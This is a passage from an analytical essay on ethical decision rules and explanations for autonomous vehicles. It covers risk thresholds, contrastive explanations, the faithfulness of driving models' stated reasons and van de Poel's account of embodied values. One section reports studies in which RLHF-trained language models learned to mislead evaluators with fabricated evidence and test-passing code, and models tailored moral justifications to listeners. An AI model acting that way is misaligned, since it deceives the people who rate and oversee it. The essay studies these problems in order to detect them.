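The explanation also changes to "Someone might have been behind the van, and protecting life comes before everything else," which gives no probability and doesn't mention traffic. A pedestrian would have little to object to, but the passenger would object to the car slowing for every patch its sensors miss, since almost every street has one.

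Speith suggests a compromise in which designers sort principles into groups and allow tradeoffs only within a group. The hospital robot could then put several minor tasks ahead of one moderately important task, but never ahead of a resuscitation. A car could similarly trade comfort against punctuality without trading either against a life. The compromise does not help at the crosswalk, because the conflict there is between life and traffic.

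A risk limit suits the crosswalk better. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) keeps a ranking of rules but gives each one a risk measure and a threshold. Options whose risk is below the threshold count as equally good under that rule, so lower-ranked rules can decide between them. With a 1 per cent limit on the chance of a hidden pedestrian, the car would treat the van almost exactly as the weighted car does.

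The two designs behave differently when more is at stake for the traffic. Suppose a long queue has formed behind the car, and keeping traffic moving now has a weight of 5. The weighted car slows only if $p$ is above 4.8 per cent. The car with a risk limit still slows whenever $p$ is above 1 per cent, however long the queue is. Its explanation is that the risk was over the limit, which anyone can check if the limit is public.

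Wongpiromsarn also points out that a car that slows near a crosswalk may make a pedestrian more likely to cross. A fuller calculation would therefore need a separate forecast for each option instead of a single $p$.

### Why this plan and not that one

People who ask why a car kept its speed often want to know why it didn't slow down instead. A contrastive explanation answers that kind of question by comparing what the system did with a particular alternative. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that generates such explanations for robots that plan.

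The planner starts with a goal and a list of facts, each true or false. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can take it, and effects, which hold afterwards. A plan is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Designers also give each action and fact a number, which is negative for something morally bad and positive for something morally good. The system can then test a plan against any of three principles. The table shows how they apply to the version of the trolley problem where a man can pull a lever to divert the trolley from five people to one.

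| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Pull the lever | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | None of its actions is bad in itself | Permissible | Permissible |
| Utilitarianism | No reachable outcome is better overall | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Do no harm | It causes nothing bad that remains true at the end | Impermissible | Permissible |

Suppose a railway controller uses a planner that follows the do-no-harm principle, and the planner recommends leaving the lever alone. The controller asks why it didn't recommend pulling the lever. The planner adds "the lever is pulled" to the planning problem as a requirement and looks for a plan that also does no harm. No such plan exists, so it drops the principle, plans again and compares the new plan with the original. Its answer is that pulling the lever is impermissible because it would cause one person's death, whereas doing nothing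 would not cause the deaths of the other five people.

The controller can then ask the same question under utilitarianism, and learn that pulling the lever is permissible because saving five lives is better than saving one. This answer helps someone looking for a better plan, but it doesn't explain the original recommendation, which the planner made on a different principle.

Krarup and colleagues tested the explanations online. They recruited 300 people and analysed responses from 245, leaving out anyone who took less than three minutes or more than thirty. Participants read a robot's judgement about pulling the lever, with an explanation based on one of the three principles. Half the explanations also covered doing nothing, which made six groups of about 40. Participants then rated how likely the same robot was to reach each of four judgements about pushing a man off a bridge to stop a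 trolley.

The explanations shaped the predictions. People who had read the utilitarian explanation thought the robot more likely to approve of pushing the man than the other groups did. The comparison with the deontological group is the most informative, because both groups had heard that pulling the lever was permissible and so must have based their different predictions on the robot's reason.

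Contrastive explanations, which also cover the alternative, tended to have stronger effects, but the difference was smaller than Krarup and colleagues expected and not statistically significant (the two closest results had p-values of 0.065 and 0.07). People may have worked out the contrast for themselves.

Every group read some explanation, so the study can't show how much better an explanation is than none. It also measured whether people could predict the robot's behavior, not whether they accepted its reasons. A pedestrian could learn to predict very accurately what a car will do even if it undervalues her safety. The planner doesn't use probabilities, so in the crosswalk case its designers would have to specify whether somebody was behind the van.

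### Who chooses the weights

A weight of 100 is a weaker preference for life than it sounds. Suppose 51,000 cars a day, as many as Waymo's daily rides in California, each pass a van that has a 0.9 per cent chance of hiding a pedestrian. That chance is just under the threshold for slowing, so all the cars keep their speed, and about 460 of them pass a hidden pedestrian. If one in 100 of those pedestrians steps out at the wrong moment, the cars hit four or five people a day to save each passenger two seconds. The weight would have to be about a million for the cars to slow at a chance of one in a million.

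Agreeing on a ranking doesn't settle the weights. Speith gives an example formula that turns ranks into evenly spaced weights. With two ranks, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and the car at the crosswalk would keep its speed unless the chance of a pedestrian was above one in three. Speith does not propose the formula for cars, but it ranks life above traffic, just as a ratio of a million to one would.

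Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe ranked rules that the company nuTonomy used for its self-driving cars. They say that, ideally, national regulations based on public debate would set the priorities, and developers would only fill the gaps. One of their examples shows why the public should want to see the ranking. In it, a car can't stop for an obstacle in its lane and would hit an oncoming vehicle if it swerved. The ranking puts avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding other collisions, so the car hits the obstacle. If the obstacle were a pedestrian who had run into the road, the explanation that the other crash would have been the company's fault would be clear, but few victims' families would accept it.

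Designers who learn the weights from people still make some choices themselves. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated driving agent on human judgements about which of two actions was more ethical. The two raters preferred self-sacrifice to minimising casualties, and the agent learned the same preference in about half the scenarios. The researchers themselves set the weights at 0.7 for the learned judgements and 0.3 for basic safety constraints. They caution that the results describe what two people preferred.

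Somebody also has to decide when priorities change. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, which may prioritize making progress over staying on its side of the road.

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) describes a delivery robot that uses ranked reasons instead of numerical weights. The robot has to cross a narrow bridge and may push people into the water if it doesn't wait for them. One rule requires it to wait if someone is on the bridge, and a higher-ranked rule requires it to rescue anyone who is drowning. If the robot gets something wrong, a human "moral judge" tells it what it should have done and why, and it adds the reason to its rules.

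This should appeal to the injured woman, since her complaint is also a reason and could in principle be used to correct the car. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues also distinguish an action justified by the reasons the robot has from one justified by all the reasons there are. A robot that has never learned to rescue people could walk past a drowning man and be justified only in the first sense.

The design had not yet been evaluated, and it treats morally relevant facts as either present or absent. At the crosswalk, designers would have to decide how likely a pedestrian must be before "someone may be behind the van" counts as a fact. That would bring back the 1 per cent threshold in a place where fewer people would think to look for it.

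### When every option breaks a principle

Principles of equal rank can conflict so that no option satisfies them all. The filter would then leave the robot with no options. Baum and colleagues ask designers to choose principles that never conflict in this way and set the remaining dilemmas aside. Speith shows that checking for such conflicts is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast for every large set of principles.

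A single principle can produce the same impasse. Suppose someone is behind the van, and designers have marked both injury and delay as bad. Under Krarup and colleagues' do-no-harm principle, keeping the same speed is impermissible if it causes an injury, and slowing is impermissible because it causes a delay. The principle doesn't compare the sizes of the harms, so it forbids both actions.

The procedure for uncertain situations always produces a choice, because at least one option has the highest score. If a car must hit one of two pedestrians and the scores are equal, it picks at random. The person it hits might accept that as a fair way to treat equal claims. But if the scores are 101 and 100, the graph looks like the graph for any ordinary decision. An honest explanation would also have to include the fact that both options broke the principle of protecting life.

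Censi and colleagues' rules measure how badly an option violates them instead of just permitting or forbidding it. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the energy transferred to human bodies. A car that can't avoid a pedestrian will then still brake as hard as it can. "No manoeuvre could have avoided you, and this one reduced the impact most" may be a good explanation of the last half-second before the collision, but the pedestrian will also want to know why the car was doing 50 km/h beside a parked van.

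### From one crosswalk to real traffic

The argument graph grows very quickly as the number of uncertain facts rises. If a car cannot determine 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether someone is behind each of 20 parked vehicles, it has about a million cases to consider. With 30 such facts, it has about a billion. The car also has to decide several times a second. Speith expects the method to run slowly and leaves shortcuts to later work.

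Planners that score rules directly, without building an argument for every case, are much faster. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) sorts nine kinds of driving rule into four tiers: safety, traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency. In simulations of 150 recorded traffic scenes, its planner made a new plan ten times a second. Each plan typically took 28 milliseconds, and at most 104. The planner also logged how far each plan broke each rule, so that an engineer could check.

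That log falls short of the explanation Baum and colleagues want. The tiers have very different weights but no strict ranking, so a large enough gain in comfort can still outweigh a small loss of safety. The collision rule also covers only objects the car is tracking, up to three at a time. It doesn't cover a child no sensor has detected, so if the car kept its speed past the van, the log might show no strain on any safety rule.

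A planner that accounts for hidden pedestrians can still behave badly. *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (Thornton, 2018) simulated a car approaching a crosswalk behind a large parked vehicle. The planner received 100 points for reaching the end of the road, lost 50 for failing to yield to a pedestrian, and lost 5 for driving faster than about 22 km/h when it couldn't see a pedestrian. When the parked vehicle hid a pedestrian, the car slowed to a crawl, came up close behind the vehicle and got stuck.

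The points explain the car's caution but not why it got stuck. Its steering software planned less far ahead at low speed, so once the car had slowed to a crawl, the software could no longer find a path around the parked vehicle. Telling a passenger only that the car had put a pedestrian's safety first would be true, but it wouldn't explain why the car wasn't moving.

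## Whether the stated reason is the real one

A planner that keeps an argument graph explains its decisions with the same reasons it used to make them. Most driverless cars now run on learned networks that keep no such record, so their explanations have to come from another source.

Suppose a red car and a grey car separately approach a crosswalk where a child is standing beside a parked van. Both brake equally hard, stop at the same line and give the passenger the explanation "I saw a child." The red car's network detected the child, and the car would have kept its speed if she hadn't been there. The grey car's network missed her, and the car braked because the van cast a long shadow across the road. Drivers in its training footage often slowed at such shadows. A separate program then wrote the grey car's explanation by choosing the most likely reason for braking near a crosswalk.

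An explanation is faithful if it states the factors that produced the decision. Both cars' explanations are morally acceptable, because a child beside the road is a good reason to brake, but only the red car's is faithful. The difference matters because the grey car braked in response to a shadow, so on a cloudy day only the red car would stop.

People wouldn't accept the grey car's explanation if they knew where it came from, but they can't tell from the explanation alone whether it is faithful.

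An explanation can faithfully report why a car braked and still be wrong about what was in the street. If the red car had mistaken a fire hydrant for a child, "I saw a child" would correctly report what made it brake, and an engineer would know to look for a fault in perception. The grey car's explanation describes the street correctly, but an engineer who relied on it would look in the wrong place.

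### Maps of what mattered

A saliency map is a common way to explain a network's output. It scores each part of an image by how much it contributed to that output, and engineers usually display the scores as a heat map. On a map of the grey car's decision, the child might appear bright red, and most people would find that explanation convincing.

Engineers can test such a map by treating it as a prediction. If the child really contributed a lot, erasing her should change the output a lot. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a standard measure of this kind, called infidelity:

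$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\phi \cdot I - \left(s(x) - s(x - I)\right)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $x$ is the image, $s(x)$ is the network's score for braking, $I$ is the part of the image the tester removes, and $\phi$ is the map's set of scores. The measure is the average squared difference between the change in $s(x)$ that the map predicts and the actual change.

Suppose the map assigns 0.6 to the child and 0.1 to the shadow. Erasing the child lowers the braking score by 0.05, while erasing the shadow lowers it by 0.7. The map's values differ from these drops by 0.55 and 0.6, so its infidelity is about 0.33. A map that assigned 0.05 to the child and 0.7 to the shadow would have zero infidelity, but it would look much worse to a passenger.

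The result depends on what the tester chooses to remove. Infidelity is also only one of several measures, and these can rank the same explanations differently. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) is about this problem.

Making maps look more sensible doesn't reliably make them more faithful either. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compared ways of training image networks to rely on the evidence people would point to. Some methods made the explanations more faithful, but less consistently than they made them look more plausible. Another reduced the network's reliance on a misleading shortcut but made its explanations less faithful.

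### A concept layer on a real car

Engineers can also build the explanation into the network. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) did this in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, using a planner trained on 80 hours of human driving. The original planner generated candidate paths, scored each one for how human it looked and chose the best. The researchers replaced the last scoring layer with two new ones. The first assigns probabilities to concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and the second scores the path using only those probabilities. In simulation, the resulting concept-wrapper network (CW-Net) performed within 1 per cent of the original on every measure.

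They then put it on a real car, on a closed course and a private lot, with an experienced safety driver at the wheel. Three episodes changed the driver's mind about the car.

The car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up area, and the driver assumed the area was the cause. The display instead showed "close to another vehicle", because cars were parked nearby. When the driver moved the car farther from them, the probability fell and the car set off again.

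At another spot the car stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", though no vehicle was there. The team removed the cone, and the car stopped in the same place with almost the same readings. This proves only that the cone wasn't the cause. The argument that the car stopped for a falsely detected vehicle depends on the system's design, in which the final layer's only input is concepts like the one displayed.

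In the cyclist tests, the car stopped safely every time, yet the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. The driver noticed and began engaging the self-driving mode at lower speeds. Later analysis showed that the planner had ignored the cyclist and chosen paths that would have hit them. Separate built-in rules had stopped the car. A passenger who judged the car only by its behaviour would have trusted the planner, and a plausible explanation about making room for cyclists would have strengthened that misplaced trust.

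Kenny and colleagues confirmed the effect online with 120 people, who followed the same events and rated how much they agreed with the driver's mistaken first guess. Average agreement was 3.37 among those given CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 among those given generic ones.

The explanations are weakest in what their concepts mean. On held-out data the classifier had a precision of 23 per cent, so most of the concepts it assigned did not match the scene's label. The display can correctly show which number led to the decision and still give that number a misleading name. CW-Net also can't explain why it classifies a scene as having a stopped vehicle ahead.

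### Cars that write out their reasons

Vision-language-action models take in camera images and text and produce a written reason and a path. Nvidia's Alpamayo, an openly available family of such models, writes one sentence linking a driving decision to its causes, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side." A second component then generates the path. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes this component as using both the sentence and the model's internal record of the images. Information about the street can therefore influence the path without passing through the stated reason.

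Researchers can test whether a vehicle's stated reason determines its path by changing the reason and seeing whether the path changes. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason and then plan, using about 50,000 samples of real driving. Their main model scored 92.56 out of 100 for its three-second plans. When they replaced the decision in its reasoning with an incompatible one from a different scene, it scored 92.39. A version with no cameras and no reasoning, which steered by a text description of the car's speed, recent movement and route, scored 92.92.

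In another test, the researchers mirrored the car's recorded movement, so a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The plan switched sides, but in every sample they inspected, the written reasoning was still a correct argument for the original direction.

These models were small and the researchers had trained them themselves, so other models might do better. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) at Uber tested published models in a driving simulator. They took a piece of reasoning that had made one model, ORION, brake and inserted it at every step of another of ORION's drives. This shortened the distance the model planned to cover by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres, so the effect did not come from the text's meaning.

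ORION's stated reasons had nonetheless matched its driving more often than those of the other models tested, so a check that only compares a car's reasons with its movements would have ranked it first. Its reasons and its braking both depended on the same picture, as they might in the grey car on a sunny afternoon.

By contrast, text about a pedestrian or a stopped car made Alpamayo 1.5 slow down on an empty road, and text telling it to accelerate made it plan to go farther. When its text mentioned a stopped car that wasn't on the road, after 5.9 seconds it was 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been.

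Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran similar tests on recordings of real streets. A model might react to any change of wording, so they also paraphrased each reason without changing its meaning and subtracted the effect of that:

$$\Delta = D(\text{path after edit},\ \text{original path}) - D(\text{path after paraphrase},\ \text{original path})$$

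$D$ is the average distance between two paths. For scale, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the results in metres. ORION was tested on different scenes from the others.

| Model | Reason deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
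| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION depend mostly on whether some text is present and much less on its content. Alpamayo 1.5 does respond to content, but even rewriting the decision moves its path only 19 per cent as far as blanking the cameras does.

Manalu and colleagues call this weak coupling, while Nguyen and colleagues call the same model's reasoning strongly causal. The disagreement is smaller than these descriptions suggest. Alpamayo had never trained on the simulator's artificial images, which probably made it rely more on text, and Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of their effects as an upper bound. The 19 per cent is not negligible either, because the rewritten decision had moved the car about two metres by the end of the planned path, which can determine whether it hits a pedestrian.

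Alpamayo 1.5 also often failed to do what it had written. In 155 scenes its text said it would move left or right, but its path ended on the stated side in only 71. AutoVLA's path matched the stated side in 187 of 202 cases on one set of scenes, although rewriting its reasons had little effect on the model. Some of Alpamayo's failures may be artefacts of this measure, because on a road that bends right, a car that nudges left within its lane still ends up to the right of where it started.

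Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, judged paths relative to the lane to account for the shape of the road. They labelled 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's reasons and paths by hand. A third of the reasons were unreliable, usually because they cited something that wasn't there, such as a lead vehicle that was in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 came with a path that didn't match. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the other 74. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning, even though ORION shows that a match proves little.

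*Lost in Fog* (2026) reports a related warning sign from tests that disturbed the sensors of Alpamayo-R1. The path shifted by 21.8 metres on average when the stated reason changed and by 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. This doesn't show that the reason controlled the path, since a severe disturbance could easily change both.

### When the explanation is wrong and the driving is fine

People draw conclusions about a car's driving from its explanations. In *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2025), 232 people watched simulated drives with spoken and written explanations. Each scene had three versions, in which the car drove identically and well but the explanation differed. One explanation was correct ("Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road"). Another wrongly gave a cyclist as the reason. The third was also wrong about what the car was doing, announcing that it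 was merging right.

| Rating from 0 to 10 | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong reason and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving ability | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that errors in the explanations lowered people's confidence in the driving, even though the driving hadn't changed. That reaction is sensible if the system that steers also produces the explanations. If it mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist, its perception may be poor, and one good stop is little evidence against that. If a separate program writes the explanations, the error is not evidence about the steering, and people will wrongly lose confidence in a car that drives well.

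The participants could catch these errors because they could see the pedestrian, but people watching the grey car couldn't catch its error because there really was a child. By the same reasoning that lowered participants' confidence in this study, the car's explanation would raise observers' confidence in a network that can't detect children.

### Rewarding what people approve of

So far the false explanations have been accidents. Training could make them systematic, by a fairly simple route:

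1. Engineers reward a system for explanations that people approve of.
2. People judge an explanation by what they can observe, which is the words, the street and the manoeuvre.
3. A false explanation can fit all of these as well as the true one does, or better.
4. So the training rewards some false explanations at least as much as the true ones.

An honest grey car would say, "The shadow on the road resembled shadows where drivers slowed down." Raters would nearly always prefer "I saw a child", so each round of training would make the honest answer rarer, even if nobody at the company wanted the car to lie. The ratings of traffic animations that Gyevnar and colleagues collected would provide this kind of reward, because the raters couldn't tell whether an explanation was true.

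The best evidence for step 4 comes from language models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on people's approval. Their models either answered questions about long passages, giving an argument for each answer, or wrote short programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and earned more for judging correctly.

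Training raised evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. When the reward was based on people's judgements of the models' arguments, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points. The models had learned to make up supporting evidence and to write code that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run.

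Those models were small by today's standards, and the evaluators were in a hurry, but they had the passage in front of them and could look things up. A passenger rating a car's explanation of its own decision has no similar way to check it, so a false explanation should win approval even more easily.

Moral language in particular wins approval easily. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) found that 299 US adults who didn't know the source rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those written by people. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with an expert, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's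 more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.

Style may explain part of this. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues this about the 2024 result, for which undergraduates wrote the human answers. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) partly controlled for style in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* by giving GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate. People still chose the model's advice 57 per cent of the time, though they rated the two about equally useful when they saw only one at a time. A small panel of academics and clergy also favoured the model's advice, but too slightly to rule out chance.

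The advice in these studies may still have been good and honest. Readers can weigh advice on its merits, whatever its source, but an explanation of why a car braked is supposed to report the actual reason. These studies show that a company could attach a language model to its cars and get moral justifications that people prefer to a philosopher's, whether or not the model has any information about why the car braked. Aharoni and colleagues warn that people may accept inaccurate moral explanations from models that "convincingly bullshit".

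Such a model might also tailor its reasons to the listener. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence of "moral mimicry", in which language models adapt their justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. A car that did this could tell its passenger that it slowed for a smoother ride and tell a pedestrian that it slowed for her safety. Both people would be pleased with the explanation they got, but they still wouldn't know how the car will behave in future.

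### People make up reasons too

A human driver who says she braked for a child may actually have braked because she flinched at a shadow. As Zerilli and colleagues noted, people often invent their reasons afterwards. They also learn from childhood, through others' approval, which excuses work. If sincere but invented reasons disqualified a driver, few people would be allowed to drive.

It would therefore be unfair to reject a car merely because its explanations are sometimes unfaithful, but it is still fair to test them. Engineers can remove the child from the car's recording and replay it a thousand times in a morning, with no memory carried over between runs. Nobody can test the woman at the crosswalk this way. Courts already check a driver's account against skid marks and phone records, and would surely replay the drive if they could.

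A false explanation also does more damage when a whole fleet gives it. A regulator who believes the grey car's explanation will leave every car with that software on the road until the weather changes.

### Truth before approval

The most direct remedy is to intervene, as the experiments above did. To tell the red car from the grey one, an engineer can erase the child from the recorded frames and run the software again. If the car still brakes, its explanation is doubtful. Manalu and colleagues did this with objects that three of the models had cited. The new reasons consistently left out the erased object, which is encouraging, but the new path didn't always match the new reason.

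Interventions can mislead when a decision has more than one sufficient cause. If the light is red and a child is crossing, the car will still stop when the child is removed from the scene, even if it detected her and would have stopped for her alone. The engineer has to remove the light as well. On a busy street there may be dozens of such combinations, and a test on recorded scenes can miss the rare one in which the explanation fails.

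Building the reason into the decision avoids some of this guesswork. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) give a demanding definition of this in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* Camera images may influence the path only through the stated reasoning, so overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" must produce a right turn, and the images must not be able to restore the original plan.

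A car that met this definition would be dangerous whenever its reasoning was wrong. Nguyen and colleagues tested Alpamayo 1.5 with a pedestrian standing near the kerb. It always stopped on its own, but hit the pedestrian in all four trials when they fed it the text "road is clear". With that text, it also crashed in three of four trials when the pedestrian was in the middle of the road, but never when a stopped car filled the lane. ORION would have avoided that mistake because its driving does not depend on the reasons it states. A separate safety layer, like the rules that stopped CW-Net's car for the cyclist, can limit the harm, but it needs to report when it caused the braking.

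Foutter and colleagues used a less strict standard in their own training. They rewarded a model both for driving well and for keeping its reasoning and path consistent with the scene and each other, as judged by a second model. The share of fully consistent outputs rose to 61 per cent, against 43 per cent for a model rewarded only for its driving, but the paths were about 5 per cent less accurate. They acknowledge that a consistent account can still be a rationalisation, because the path may come from a process that bypasses the text. Their judge, like a passenger, has access only to the model's outward behaviour, so a model could learn to satisfy it as Wen and colleagues' models learned to satisfy people.

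This suggests that engineers should first test whether an explanation is faithful, using interventions that weren't used in training. They should discard any explanation that fails, even one that people would approve of, and only then ask people whether the reasons given in the remaining explanations are acceptable. Approval can still help engineers choose between two true explanations, such as a list of probabilities and a plain sentence about the van.

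A company could still choose the most flattering of several true reasons and leave out the rest, so the test has to cover omissions too. If the car kept its speed partly because the passenger was late, removing the deadline should reveal that reason.

Sometimes no true explanation will be acceptable. The woman with the broken leg may learn that the software gave her safety too little weight, and no wording will make her accept that. A system trained for approval would have given her a false explanation that she liked better, and the company would have had one less reason to change the weight.

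## What it means for a system to embody a value

Suppose the company does change the weight, sends the new software to every car, and announces that its vehicles now respect safety and fairness. Official guidelines for AI include similar principles. In 2019, for example, an expert group advising the European Union listed respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The woman with the broken leg may well ask whether the company's announcement is true. A car can't care about fairness as a judge can, so it isn't obvious what would make the announcement true.

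The philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed in 2020 that a system embodies a value if, when used properly, it serves that value because its designers designed it to.

### Values and reasons

Van de Poel starts from the idea that if something has value, there are reasons to favour it, for instance by admiring it, protecting it or using it with care. These reasons can exist even if nobody acts on them, and people can favour things without good reason. The residents who thought that saving two seconds was worth injuring people from the hostel, for example, valued their time too highly.

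The reasons must also come from the thing itself. If you have promised somebody an object, you have a reason to protect it from theft, but that reason comes from your promise and doesn't show that the object is worth anything. Philosophers call this the "wrong kind of reasons" problem. Similarly, an operator's offer to pay for a new school gives a town a reason to welcome its driverless fleet, but the offer has no bearing on whether the cars are safe.

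### Intended, embodied and realised value

The intended value is the one designers aim for, and the realised value is the one that results when the system is used. Van de Poel thinks neither shows what value the system itself has.

A company might sincerely aim for safety and still build a car that doesn't respond to parked vans. Its good intentions reflect well on the designers, but they don't show that the car itself embodies safety.

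Results can also mislead. Van de Poel imagines a self-driving car that causes a fatal accident. One crash doesn't show that the car is unsafe, because the circumstances may have been exceptional or somebody may have misused it. A car can also have a clean record without being safe. Suppose each parked van carries a one-in-1,000 chance that somebody steps out from behind it too late for a car doing 50 km/h to stop. A car that never slows down has about a 61 per cent chance of passing 500 vans without hitting anyone. Results also come too late for people who want to know whether a car is safe before it drives down their street.

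The embodied value depends on the system itself. Van de Poel sets two conditions:

1. The designers designed the system for the value.
2. The system is conducive to the value, meaning that it serves or respects the value when people use it properly.

The second must also hold because of the first.

A sea dike meets both conditions for embodying safety because engineers build dikes to protect people from floods, and dikes do protect them. A bread knife can kill, but it doesn't embody killing because its designers made it to cut bread. A badly designed pacemaker doesn't embody well-being because it fails to improve patients' lives, even though its designers meant it to.

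The link between the conditions excludes lucky successes. For example, engineers might add a warning sound to protect hidden pedestrians, but the sound turns out to be useless. The same car might slow beside parked vans because another team wanted to save battery power on streets with frequent stops. The car would be safe, as its designers intended, but not because of anything they did for safety. If the company later fitted a bigger battery, the second team might remove the slowing without realising that it protected anyone.

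The three kinds of value also help locate a fault. If a well-designed car hits people because its operator sends it out with dirty sensors, the operator should change how they use the car. If the car ignores vans even when used properly, engineers must redesign it. And if it causes a harm that nobody had considered, the designers may need to design for an additional value.

### From the car to the whole system

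A driverless car also depends on roads, laws and staff. Van de Poel therefore applies the account to whole systems, which he divides into five parts.

| Part | Example in a driverless fleet | How it relates to values |
|---|---|---|
| Technical artifacts | Brakes, cameras | Can embody values |
| Human agents | Engineers, remote supervisors, passengers | Have values and can build them into other things |
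| Institutions | Traffic laws, the company's rules for approving software | Can embody values |
| Artificial agents | Driving software that adapts | Can embody values and later lose them |
| Technical norms | Limits in code that the driving software must obey | Can embody values |

People don't embody values, because nobody designed them. They can depart from their instructions, which makes them a risk to the system, but they can also improvise. A remote supervisor might stop every car near a school because she has heard that children are running out of a burning building, even if no rule covers that case.

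An institution embodies a value if people made it to serve that value and it does so when everyone concerned follows it. The Dutch rule that cars must drive on the right embodies traffic safety. But a rule can embody a value without realising it in practice. For example, a company might require supervisors to review every near-miss report but give them so many that they approve the reports unread.

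Technical norms regulate software roughly as institutions regulate people, except that designers can, in principle, write a norm that the software always obeys. Van de Poel thinks researchers have concentrated too much on building ethics into artificial agents, and that technical norms may sometimes be a better place for it. One example would be a fixed speed limit beside any crosswalk with a blocked view.

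Hardly anyone designs an entire system of this kind, since a fleet is added to streets and laws that existed long before it. Van de Poel therefore relaxes the first condition, so that a system embodies a value if the components people designed for that value make the system conducive to it. The other components need not embody the value.

In the car with the concept display, described in the previous section, for example, the learned planner ignored a cyclist, but separate built-in rules stopped the car. If engineers wrote those rules to protect people, the car as a whole could embody safety towards cyclists even though its planner did not. By contrast, suppose a fleet injures nobody on one street only because parents there no longer let their children out. No component designed for safety made the street safer, so the fleet doesn't embody safety there.

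### How a fleet can lose a value

Unlike a dike, driving software can change with experience. Van de Poel says that an artificial agent "disembodies" a value if it adapts until it no longer serves that value. He writes in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* that systems that learn are more prone to unintended consequences and harder to control than traditional ones.

A hypothetical fleet passes parked vans at 30 km/h. Every four weeks, the company retrains the software on recent drives and passenger ratings, which are slightly higher for quicker trips. Each update makes the cars 1 km/h faster beside vans, a change too small for anyone to notice. With the braking figures from the earlier crosswalk example, a car at 30 km/h stops in about 9 metres. After the twelfth update, less than a year later, the cars pass vans at 42 km/h and need nearly 16 metres, so they can no longer stop for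 a child who steps out 15 metres ahead.

The company still aims at safety, and its design documents may not have changed. The first condition still holds, but the second has failed. Any finding that "the car" embodies safety therefore applies to one version of the software, and somebody has to check it again after the next update.

Engineers who retrain a fleet are redesigning it, so the fleet isn't quite changing by itself. This is useful to a regulator because a person approves each update and could refuse it. If each car learned separately on the road, two cars of the same model might embody different values within a week without anyone having approved the difference.

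Van de Poel recommends monitoring the values that a system actually realises and redesigning it continually. Software can do some of the monitoring, but he thinks people should remain involved. He notices that this is somewhat paradoxical, because a system that acts more independently seems to need people less, yet its ability to change makes their supervision necessary. He also suggests preventing the system from altering some technical norms. A fixed limit of 30 km/h beside parked vans would have prevented the gradual increase, although it couldn't adjust to a street where even 30 is too fast.

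A fleet can also fall behind because people's values change. According to *Value Change and Technological Design*, by van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, existing approaches tend to assume that designers can establish the relevant values once. But sustainability, for example, was not always a relevant value in the design of energy technologies. A car might embody every value its designers intended but lack one that people have since found reason to demand.

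### Whether technology can have values at all

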